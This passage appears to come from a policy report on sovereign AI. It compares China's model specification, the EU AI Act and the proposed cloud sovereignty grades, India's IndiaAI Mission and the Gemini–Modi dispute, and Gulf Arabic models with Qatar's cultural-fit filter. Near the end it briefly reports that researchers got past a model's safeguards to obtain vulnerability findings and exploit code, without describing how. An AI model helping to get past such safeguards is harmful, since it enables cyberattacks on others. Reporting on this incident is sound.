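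The Chinese specification is looser than the mathematical proposals described earlier. A model can pass even if it gives unacceptable answers to one risky question in ten, and terms such as "national image" leave the regulator wide discretion. But it is specific enough to show where a global specification would meet resistance. China could easily accept a common ban on helping terrorists, since its providers must already prevent such content. A common duty to answer factual questions about any government's record would be harder to accept, because providers in China could not fulfil it without breaking Chinese rules. The government, which hosted the signing of an agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, would have to change its own specification or secure an exception.

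## What does the European Union want from European AI?

The European Union regulates AI and pursues technological sovereignty through separate measures. The AI Act, a 2024 law, sets rules for AI sold or used in the 27 member states, whoever makes it. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented the Technological Sovereignty Package, a set of proposals for reducing dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and AI. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), one of the package's two bills, describes the AI Act in its introduction as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and adds that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty".

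### Values in the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI. Nobody may use AI to manipulate people in ways that cause serious harm, to predict from personality profiles alone who will commit a crime, or to give people a "social score" that leads to unjustified treatment. Employers and schools may not use it to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack. These bans reflect fairly definite views about privacy and state power that not all democracies share. British police, for example, scan crowds with live facial recognition under much looser rules.

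The Act allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must also document the model, publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public safety or fundamental rights. The developer must then test for these risks and reduce them. This duty comes closest to governing a chatbot's answers, but it leaves most of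 the detail to the developer.

The AI Act has no list of forbidden opinions, whereas Chinese developers have to test their models on questions about the political system. A chatbot in Europe may condemn the EU, however harshly. Some national laws do restrict what it can say, such as the French and German laws against Holocaust denial, but those laws were written for human speech.

The Act applies to foreign developers if they put a model or system on the EU market, and in some cases if people in the EU use its output. A non-EU developer of general-purpose models must normally appoint a representative in the EU. The copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, so a company that trained its model lawfully in Texas still needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3 percent for breaches of the rules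 on general-purpose models.

In 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval by the Council, where the member states' governments vote, at the end of June. The amendments also added a ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The main dates are now these:

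| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and border control | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

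The rules on hiring, credit and border control, where AI most obviously affects people's rights, are therefore still a year away.

### Grading the sovereignty of cloud and AI services

The Commission's case for the sovereignty package is mostly about supply. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold over 70 percent. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) that "we cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology that runs hospitals and energy grids. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that the package's large sums, including €200 billion for data centres by 2036, are mostly targets for attracting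 investment.

The Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels", each of which includes all the requirements of the levels below it. To have a service assigned a level, a provider applies to the authority in the member state where it has its head office, and the other member states get 60 days to object. If they can't agree, the Commission decides. The table combines the bill's rules on checking, the summary of requirements in RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, and the assessment of American companies' chances in Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026).

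| Level | Main requirement | How it is checked | Could large American cloud companies qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data kept in the EU | Provider's own assessment | Yes |
| 2 | Safeguards against foreign control | Independent audit | Possibly, through ventures with a European majority owner |
| 3 | No foreign control, and rules on EU staff | Independent audit | Only if the Commission makes an exception for their country |
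| 4 | European development and full European control | Independent audit | No |

The United States would struggle to get an exception at level 3. To qualify, a foreign country must have no power to make a provider hand over data unlawfully, disrupt a service or apply sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. But American sanctions law binds American companies wherever they operate. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* concludes that a provider's grade would depend more on its ownership and home jurisdiction than on its engineering.

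Public bodies would have to follow the grades when buying services, with level 1 as the minimum. Each member state would also have to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as health, energy, policing and defence, and decide whether each needs level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it found too low, and a body using a service below the required level would have at most 12 months to switch. A town library could probably keep using an American cloud company, but an army might have to change provider. Blancato estimates that only 1 percent of public-sector data would need level 4.

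Public buyers could ignore the grades if no adequate graded service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had failed, or if compliance would bring "disproportionate cost". The bill doesn't define that term, as Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* points out, so the exception could be wide.

These rules apply to AI because the legal definition of a cloud service includes remotely hosted AI systems, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). A ministry would need a graded service to use a chatbot over the internet, but apparently not to run a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines.

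Under a separate rule, buyers in public tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems would have to give bids some credit for "Union added value", such as European software, models or chips. The credit must not decide who wins the contract, and the bill suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

None of this concerns how a model answers. A service could get a high grade even if its chatbot disparaged the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, provided that it met the requirements on ownership and data security. Elsewhere in the package, the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) promises that planned "AI gigafactories", very large public-private computing centres, will support innovation "built on European values and under European law". It explains in the same sentence that they will do this through data and management services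 that follow European standards and are subject to EU jurisdiction.

The bill is still in progress, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November. Parliament presented a report on it a week earlier, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. It would apply only a year after entering into force, so it would not apply to public buyers until at least the end of 2027.

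### European models

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, is Europe's best-known model developer. It is a private business with American investors, including Nvidia, although the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025. It sells models that customers can run on their own machines and gives others away as open weights, which some national projects have adapted. Its models are still behind the best American and Chinese ones.

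OpenEuroLLM is a public research project that began in February 2025, with about 20 universities, companies and computing centres and a budget of some €37 million. It aims to produce open models for all 24 official EU languages and several others. Its early releases were small reference models, each mainly for one language. Researchers use them to compare training data and methods, but the models are not a substitute for ChatGPT.

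Portugal's government paid for Amália, which Jungco (2026), in *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*, describes as the country's first open-source model for European Portuguese. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so a model trained on available Portuguese text tends to write Brazilian Portuguese. Amália's purpose is therefore partly cultural, but the foreign influence it corrects comes from a friendly country with the same language.

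None of the three seems to have a public specification of European values comparable to OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenEuroLLM's founders promised "European values", but meant to secure them by working within EU law. That is a thin idea of values, since an American company that obeys the AI Act meets the same test. But it leaves users free to disagree about politics and religion, which may be sensible for a model serving people from Portugal to Finland.

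The new bill wouldn't change this. It would provide public computing for "frontier AI" projects, meaning work on models near or beyond the current best. If the EU had enough computing, it would at least match what member states contribute. A project would have to be pioneering, involve at least three member states and pool their resources. It would not have to follow any specification of how the model should behave.

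### The Brussels effect

The EU wants to depend less on foreign companies, yet its rules also shape products that people use elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company must follow EU rules to sell in the EU's large market. If making several versions is expensive, it may apply those rules to the product it sells everywhere. Governments elsewhere may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already follow them.

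The EU's AI rules should spread abroad most easily when they govern training. If a developer leaves out texts whose owners have objected under EU copyright law, the model will lack them wherever it is used. Apertus's Swiss developers designed it with the AI Act's transparency rules in mind, although Switzerland is outside the EU. Bans on particular uses probably spread less easily, because a company can stop selling emotion-reading software to European employers and keep selling it to others. Companies can also withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did with Llama 4, whose licence bars people and companies based there from building on it.

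Supporters of the EU's approach would say that it protects universal rights rather than imposing European values. Privacy and equality before the law are in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and more than 170 states have ratified the UN treaty on civil and political rights. On this view, a Kenyan whose data is better protected because of an EU law is getting protection she was already entitled to. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has drafted an AI convention that states outside Europe can join.

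Critics reply that agreeing on a right doesn't settle how to apply it. Almost every government accepts a right to privacy, but they disagree about whether police may scan faces in a crowd, and the AI Act gives one answer. Developers in poorer countries may have to pay to comply with rules they had no vote on, and Bradford discusses the charge that this is "regulatory imperialism". The Trump administration also objects to EU technology policies that it believes disadvantage American companies, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank.

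The universal-rights defence is strongest for broad principles and the worst abuses. It is much weaker for the exact list of permitted police uses, which European politicians settled by bargaining. It does not justify the sovereignty grades, which favour European ownership however well a foreign company respects people's rights. The Commission denies that the package is protectionist, and it can cite real risks. Mondaq reports that a leading American model was abruptly suspended nine days after the launch.

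### Disagreement among member states

European governments disagree about how much independence to seek. Blancato reports that France wants to favour European suppliers while Germany wants a more inclusive approach, and that the Commission left out an explicit "Buy European" rule to avoid American retaliation. Yet France's domestic intelligence agency extended a contract with the American company Palantir in December 2025. Estonia has piloted ChatGPT in its schools. According to RUSI, an earlier plan for a common EU cloud security certificate stalled when sovereignty requirements conflicted with national interests. The new grades could run into similar trouble, because member states would do most of the enforcement and American companies could seek contracts in the more lenient ones.

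Governments have also disagreed about the AI Act. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, France's best hope of a European alternative to foreign AI, had also lobbied against strict rules, and in 2025 its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause of the Act.

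The disagreements extend to fundamental rights. In 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act. The Act does let each member state decide whether its police may use live facial recognition for the purposes it permits, and set stricter limits.

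## What do India and the Gulf states want from national models?

India, like the European Union, has to serve people who do not share a language. Its constitution recognises 22 languages, and only about one Indian in ten speaks English. The Indian government mostly wants AI that works in those languages, costs little and comes from Indian companies, although in 2024 it also threatened Google over a chatbot's answer about the prime minister. Gulf governments want models that work well in Arabic. Their researchers also write openly about religion and family morals, and a Qatari team has built a filter that scores answers for cultural fit. Yet Gulf states also eagerly buy American AI.

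### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about ₹104 billion ($1.1 billion) over five years. The mission allocated about 44 percent of this to computing, about 19 percent each to developing models and financing start-ups, and 0.2 percent to "Safe and Trusted AI", the part most closely related to how models should behave.

India's government subsidises Indian teams that rent AI chips from private companies, bringing the price down to about ₹65 (70 cents) an hour, and picks some teams for larger support. It does not build a national model itself. 김 reports that the shared pool had more than 45,000 chips by June 2026, and that the call for model proposals that opened in January 2025 drew 506 applications. By August the government had chosen 20, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute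 Projects* (2026). Twelve are large models that handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are small language models. The government had also granted 237 projects a total of about 9.3 million chip-hours at the subsidised price.

BharatGen, a consortium of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, got the largest single award, nearly a tenth of the Mission's budget. Its first model, described in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), has only 2.9 billion parameters, but the team trained it from scratch, with more than a quarter of the training text in Indian languages. The team also built a tokenizer for Indian scripts. A tokenizer cuts text into the short pieces that a model reads, and one designed for English cuts a Tamil or Hindi word into many more pieces than an English word. The user then pays more for the same sentence, and less text fits into a conversation.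 BharatGen showed the model's successor, Param2, at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. It has 17 billion parameters and covers all 22 constitutional languages. The award is meant to fund work up to a model of as many as a trillion parameters.

Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, was the first company chosen for the Mission, in April 2025. A month later it released Sarvam-M, built on a model from Mistral, and many Indian commentators asked why a sovereign model needed a French base. Sarvam trained its next two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, from scratch on subsidised chips and released the weights in early 2026. Much of its other work is on speech. It has supplied voice services to the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's identity system, because many people who need to correct a record cannot easily type or read a form.

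These choices are about access. A farmer who asks in Odia about a crop subsidy wants a correct answer she can understand, and she would probably accept it from an American model if the model worked well in Odia and her state could afford it. Foreign models have become much better at India's larger languages since 2024, so language alone is now a weaker argument for Indian models, except for the smaller languages and for speech.

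### What India has funded lately

The most recent award went to Socket AI, a company with about 20 employees. In early December 2026 it announced $27 million of funding, including $21 million from the government. According to 김, $17.6 million of the public money is computing, $1.8 million is data storage and only $1.6 million is cash. The government can convert 60 percent of its support into shares and gives the rest as a grant, so it could profit if the company does well.

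The computing amounts to 1,536 Nvidia chips for a year, or about 13.5 million chip-hours. If ANI's figure for August is right, one company of 20 people is getting more computing than the government had granted to those 237 projects together. India is giving small amounts of computing to many projects and large amounts to a few teams.

Socket's first model, Eka-1, has 26.3 billion parameters and is aimed at mathematics, coding and reasoning. The company trained it on India's 22 languages and about 20 others from poorer countries, including Burmese and Sinhala, and published the weights. The final training run cost $2 million to $3 million. Socket's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, says private investors had wanted him to build applications on existing models instead. He now plans to sell to defence, finance and cybersecurity customers who worry about the security of foreign models. The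 sales plan and the terms of the grant seem to have little to do with Indian values.

Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) reports that India's cabinet approved ₹1.27 trillion (roughly $14 billion) for chips in July, about twelve times the whole IndiaAI budget. The government said it wanted economic growth, national security through resilient supply chains, and technological leadership.

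India's states are spending as well. In August the cabinet of Chhattisgarh, in central India, approved a ₹5 billion AI mission intended to support more than 300 start-ups, according to Hindustan Times' *Chhattisgarh cabinet clears ₹500 crore AI Mission; to support over 300 startups* (2026). CNAS also lists new projects in Tamil Nadu and Odisha. Tamil Nadu's politicians have resisted the spread of Hindi for decades, so its government may not regard a model from Delhi as its own.

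### The dispute over Gemini and Modi

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of "implementing policies that some experts have characterized as fascist", and mentioned his party's Hindu nationalism, its crackdown on dissent and violence against religious minorities. It was much more evasive when asked the same about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Screenshots of the answers spread quickly on X.

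Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, said Gemini's answer directly violated India's rules for internet platforms and several provisions of the criminal code. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics. Chandrasekhar replied that unreliability did not exempt a company from the law.

On 1 March, ahead of a general election due to start in April, the ministry sent platforms an advisory. It required them to ensure that their AI produced no unlawful content, showed no bias or discrimination and did not threaten the integrity of elections. They also needed the government's explicit permission before offering Indians any model that was unreliable or still under test, a description that fits every language model. Founders and investors protested, and lawyers doubted that the ministry could create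 a licensing system by advisory. Chandrasekhar said that start-ups were exempt. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement, which dropped the permission requirement but kept the passages on bias and elections, along with a duty to label unreliable models. Meanwhile, Google announced that Gemini would refuse questions about the Indian election, a restriction it was also applying in other countries.

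The objection here was clearly to a foreign model's answer. Nobody had cut off India's access to anything, and the answer was in fluent English. It is less clear what the government objected to. Chandrasekhar called the answer illegal, even though Gemini had attributed the charge to others instead of making it. A charitable reading is that the government wanted even treatment, with Gemini declining to judge Modi as it had declined to judge Trump. Plenty of people who dislike Modi could agree with that, but Chandrasekhar did not call the answer uneven. A rule against such answers would have protected a serving politician, a few weeks before an election, from a description that Indian newspapers print.

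The government responded with regulation and did not ask for an Indian chatbot. Plans for the IndiaAI Mission came before the dispute. Modi announced them in December 2023, and the cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024, six days after the first advisory. A national model would also have been a poor remedy, since any Indian news used to train it would contain the same accusations.

India has not followed up with anything like China's rules. Guidelines that the ministry published in November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for the time being. Rules from February 2026 require labels on AI-generated images, sound and video, and quick removal of unlawful content, but they do not prescribe what a chatbot must say about politics. So the episode shows that India's government will put pressure on a foreign company over a political answer, though not that such answers are why it funds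 models. (India's reaction when an American supplier suspended a model in June 2026 was about access, and belongs with that subject.)

### Who builds the Gulf's models

Three Gulf states have well-known models. All the main developers are public bodies or work closely with them, but they began in different ways:

| Model | Country | Developer | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute, run by the Abu Dhabi government | From scratch |
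| Jais 2 | United Arab Emirates | A state-backed AI university with Inception, an Abu Dhabi company, and Cerebras, an American chipmaker | From scratch |
| ALLaM | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) | Meta's Llama 2, for most of the first versions |
| Fanar 2.0 | Qatar | Qatar Computing Research Institute | Google's Gemma 3 |

Falcon is the hardest of these models to explain by values. When the institute released it in 2023, it was among the strongest open-weight models in the world, but it had learned mainly from English web pages and some European languages. The developers trained the largest version, with 180 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud. They released an Arabic Falcon only in 2025, after adding 32,000 Arabic tokens to an existing Falcon model's vocabulary and training it further on text originally written in Arabic rather than translated. For two years, the Emirates'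 most famous model was poor at the national language. Its aim was probably to bring the country attention and researchers, which it did.

Jais began with the modest aim of stimulating research on Arabic language technology, according to *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023). The technical report *Jais 2* (2026) is more ambitious and describes the new models as developed "in the Arab world for the Arab world". The developers trained them on supercomputers in California that Cerebras had built with G42, Inception's parent company.

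Qatar has moved in the opposite direction from India's Sarvam. *Fanar* (2025), the first report on the Qatari system, describes two models, one trained from scratch, and names the communications ministry as sponsor and sovereign AI as the goal. For the second generation, the team dropped the from-scratch model and adapted one from Google. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) still claims "no dependency on external AI providers". That is true in the sense that Google cannot take back the weights and the institute runs everything on its own machines. But the claim is a stretch, because Google did the original training of the main model and the system's 256 chips came from Nvidia. Adapting Google's model was still sensible, because the team had little computing power, Arabic makes up only about 0.5 percent of the web, and the adapted model beat its predecessor on every test the team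 compared.

### How Arabic and Islam enter the models

Developers can add local content through training data, and the Jais team has described this in the most detail. The model's training text includes 624 billion tokens of Arabic, or 28 percent of the mix in the main phase. The cleaning software spells out religious expressions that Arabic typists can enter as a single character, such as the blessing that follows the Prophet's name, so that the model learns them as words. The team also collected Arabic poetry, literature, science and religious texts with their interpretations. Experts corrected individual entries in the religious material by hand for accuracy and "cultural sensitivity".

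*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped the Saudi authority compile ALLaM's data. This is a good way to obtain clean Arabic text that isn't on the web. It may also have given the model a government's view of the country, since the experiment described earlier showed that text from Chinese state media can shift a model's answers about leaders and institutions. But the number of organisations doesn't show what they sent, and government documents also include technical material, such as manuals on water pipes, that isn't propaganda.

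The published account of ALLaM's training is mostly about language. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024), in *ALLaM*, compare this training to learning a second language. They added Arabic words and parts of words to an English model's vocabulary, then trained the model on both languages together so that it would not lose its English. Further training on people's preferences between answers made it score better than some larger models.

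For post-training, the Jais team wrote sets of questions and answers on Islam, poetry, food and dream interpretation, which has a long tradition in Islamic scholarship. The effect was uneven. On dream interpretation, the largest Jais 2 model got 85 percent right, compared with 63 percent for the best open model from another developer. On four tests of general Arabic culture, it averaged 69.6 percent, barely ahead of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model not built specifically for Arabic, at 68.6 percent. On Islamic inheritance law, Jais got 39 percent and Qwen got 55 percent.

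Islamic law gives fixed shares of an estate to particular relatives, and Gulf courts apply those shares, so a Muslim widow who asks what she will inherit needs the right figure. Fanar therefore uses a component called Fanar-Sadiq to recognise religious questions and send each to a specialised tool, instead of relying on the language model's general knowledge. One tool retrieves verses of the Quran, others work out inheritance shares or *zakat* (the annual alms that Muslims owe), and others give prayer times or handle questions of Islamic law. The system also marks Quranic quotations and checks them after the model has written its answer, because a made-up verse would be a serious matter for a believer. A foreign company could build the same tools without its developers being Muslim, and many Muslims outside the Gulf would be glad to have them.

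### A filter for cultural fit

Qatar's filter, FanarGuard, goes further. It is a separate small model that scores each answer from 1 to 5 on both harmlessness and "cultural alignment". Abbas and colleagues trained it on 468,000 questions and answers in Arabic and English. They link the project's independence to "alignment with national values".

Three of the sample answers are safe but culturally misaligned. In one, a user asks whether to keep away from parents who disapprove of their way of life, and the answer is that distance is fine if it protects the user's mental health. In another, a user asks whether sex before marriage is permissible, and the answer is that it is a personal choice if both people consent. The third is a recipe for Caribbean cake soaked in rum. The answer to a request for a song in the style of the Quran is both unsafe and culturally misaligned.

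The examples mix several kinds of norm. Sex outside marriage is a crime in Qatar, so a model that calls it entirely acceptable at least leaves out something the user should know. Advice about parents is a matter of custom, and Qatari families surely differ on it. Baking with rum is forbidden to observant Muslims but not to the many Christians and Hindus who live in Doha. The filter reduces all of this to a single number, although an operator can set the two thresholds separately to block dangerous answers while allowing answers about baking with rum.

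The team derived the norms from "regional sensitivities" and from records of how people used Fanar, then had AI models write and grade the training examples. No legislature or public survey set the norms. The people who graded 1,448 answers for cultural fit were not very consistent, differing from one another by 0.8 points on average on the five-point scale. On a common measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.64, and the filter was nearly as consistent at 0.54.

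None of the published examples is about politics. In all three countries it is a crime to insult the ruler or Islam, so a chatbot that criticised the ruler could cause trouble for its operator. The technical reports on Jais, ALLaM and Fanar have no equivalent of the Chinese standard's list of 31 risks, with sample sizes and pass marks. Perhaps the developers restrict political answers without saying so, or perhaps they have relied on users to be careful. Humain, the company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund that runs the public chat service for ALLaM, presents its product as fluent in Islamic and Arab culture and compliant with Saudi data law. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, could test the service only as an ordinary user because it was closed to inspection. He put 23 prompts to it five times each, used three American language models to judge the answers,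 and concluded that it was robust and "culturally grounded".

### Why Abu Dhabi also buys from OpenAI

On 2 November 2026 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi watched officials and executives sign four agreements with OpenAI, according to a state news agency report in Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). ADNOC, the national oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations. Mubadala, a state investment fund, will use them to analyse investments and judge risks. Inception42, another company in the G42 group, signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's products to government, businesses and schools.

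The fourth agreement covers "Machine-Readable Government". Officials convert a set of policies and regulations into a form that software can process, and OpenAI's models help check whether permit and certificate applications comply. Each assessment cites the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the pilot is already running on food imports.

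This arrangement lets Abu Dhabi apply its own law through a foreign model. If the food authority restricts an ingredient, it can add the restriction to the rules that the system reads. The model does not need to have been trained to know the restriction or to favor it. The processing also happens on chips inside the UAE, which addresses concerns about data leaving the country. But Abu Dhabi does not get the model itself, and OpenAI can still change or withdraw it within the terms of the contract.

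The stated reasons for buying are economic. In September 2025, after a visit by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the president's office said that cooperation would support an "integrated AI ecosystem" and a knowledge-based economy, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025). The 2026 announcement adds productivity and competitiveness. Another reason is that the local models are not good enough for some of this work. Jais 2 can process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, perhaps a dozen pages of English, so an investment fund could not give it a thousand-page prospectus all at once.

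Foreign models may even be ahead on culture. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) found that commercial models scored highest for cultural appropriateness in both Arabic and English, above open models such as Jais that the researchers had tuned to be culturally appropriate. An AI model did the scoring, so the result warrants some caution. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) reported that an Arabic adaptation of China's DeepSeek-R1 averaged 80.2 on seven Arabic tests, compared with 74.9 for the largest Arabic Falcon model.

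Politics also matters, because the Gulf states need American export licences for the best Nvidia chips and Washington is more willing to grant them to partners. G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Saudi Arabia has made similar choices. Humain buys thousands of Nvidia chips, and in 2025 it agreed to host a large data centre for Elon Musk's xAI and offer xAI's Grok models in the kingdom.

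Jais can still be useful to a government that buys from OpenAI. One G42 company helps develop Jais, and another distributes OpenAI's models. A government can use GPT for work on oil fields and permits, and keep a local model both for Arabic poetry and religious questions and as a backup if relations with Washington worsen. It could also ask the American supplier for a local edition, and OpenAI has reportedly planned a version of ChatGPT for the UAE.

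### Which demands concern values?

A government's demands for a national model can concern service, values or who owns the industry. One way to separate the first two is to imagine a foreign model that is fluent, cheap and hosted inside the country. A government that would be satisfied with this model wanted a service, while one that would still object to the content of an answer cares about values.

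| Demand | Would such a foreign model satisfy it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| India: text and speech in 22 languages | Yes | Service |
| India: Indian model companies and chips | No, the owners would be foreign | Industry |
| India: no answer like Gemini's about Modi | Only if the supplier changed its answers | Values |
| Gulf: fluent Arabic, including dialects | Yes | Service |
| Gulf: accurate Quran quotations and inheritance shares | Yes, with the right tools | Mostly service |
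| Gulf: no approval of premarital sex or recipes with alcohol | Only with a filter or different training | Values |
| Abu Dhabi: quicker permits and investment analysis | Yes, and it has bought this from OpenAI | Service |

Most of the spending is in the rows marked service or industry. A filter costs very little compared with a data centre, so a government could spend little on values and still care a great deal about them.

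The Gulf states would also find it easier than India to write their values down. Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE each have a state religion, a ruling family and a short chain of command, so officials can settle on an answer and tell a public institute to use it. Their answers differ, though. The UAE, unlike Qatar, has relaxed its law on sex outside marriage since 2020, so even the example in Fanar's filter would need a different legal note in Dubai.

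India's constitution makes the state secular, and its people include about 200 million Muslims and tens of millions of Christians and Sikhs. Its states have their own elected governments and often different laws. Slaughtering a cow is legal in Kerala, within limits, and a serious crime in Uttar Pradesh, so a model that gave one national answer about the law would be wrong in one of them. Indians also disagree deeply about whether cow slaughter is morally wrong. An Indian government could still impose an official view. The first advisory of March 2024 suggests that some ministers would like the power to do so, but it lasted only two weeks, and a government that tried would face courts, opposition parties and state governments.

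Most residents of Qatar and the UAE are foreigners, so the Gulf is more diverse than official accounts suggest. Indians are the largest national group in the UAE and far outnumber its citizens. Many of them will use AI services chosen by Emirati officials while in the UAE, and services subsidised by Indian officials when they are in India.

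## Do states fear foreign values or foreign control of access?

Ministers, chip sellers and critics mainly explain the push for sovereign AI as resistance to foreign values, insurance against foreign suppliers, or industrial policy justified publicly on cultural grounds.

Jensen Huang appeals to the fear of foreign values when he warns governments not to let other people produce their nation's intelligence. SEA-LION's developers and the Qatari team that built a filter for cultural fit had a similar worry about American models. China's government takes this worry furthest, since it treats some answers as a danger to its political system.

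French officials talk mostly about protecting France from foreign suppliers that could cut off its access, expose its data or charge too much. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) gives two precedents for a cut-off. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an executive order from President Trump, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court, Nicolas Guillou, has lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. The council also expects AI to become more expensive, because companies have heavily subsidised access so far and may stop once they go public.

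The industrial explanation comes mainly from critics. The AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* argues that India is using "the banner of sovereign AI" to build up chip manufacturing and cloud computing, and that its focus on ethical regulation also helps the government gain control over AI development. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister in the Gemini dispute, was fairly open about the commercial side. He said India could have been content with any thriving AI industry, whether Google, Meta or Indian companies drove it, but "we certainly don't think that is enough", as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024).

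### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later the US government issued an export-control directive covering both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could in principle have kept using them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

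The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same, and that such a narrow failure did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but nobody involved suggested the dispute was about the model's political or moral views.

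The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for research.

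Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported in early July that Washington had kept its restrictions on that model, whereas Anthropic said the controls on both models were gone. Either way, international partners were still waiting while Anthropic discussed their access with the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had received a similar request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

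### How France and India responded

*'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collects statements from seven European politicians who complained about losing access to Fable 5. None objected to anything the model had told its users. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure that others could "unplug". Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote, "I want my #Anthropic Claude Fable 5 back!", although he might have been expected to dislike a Californian chatbot's values. The politicians were reacting to a cut-off, so their statements don't show how much they care about values at other times.

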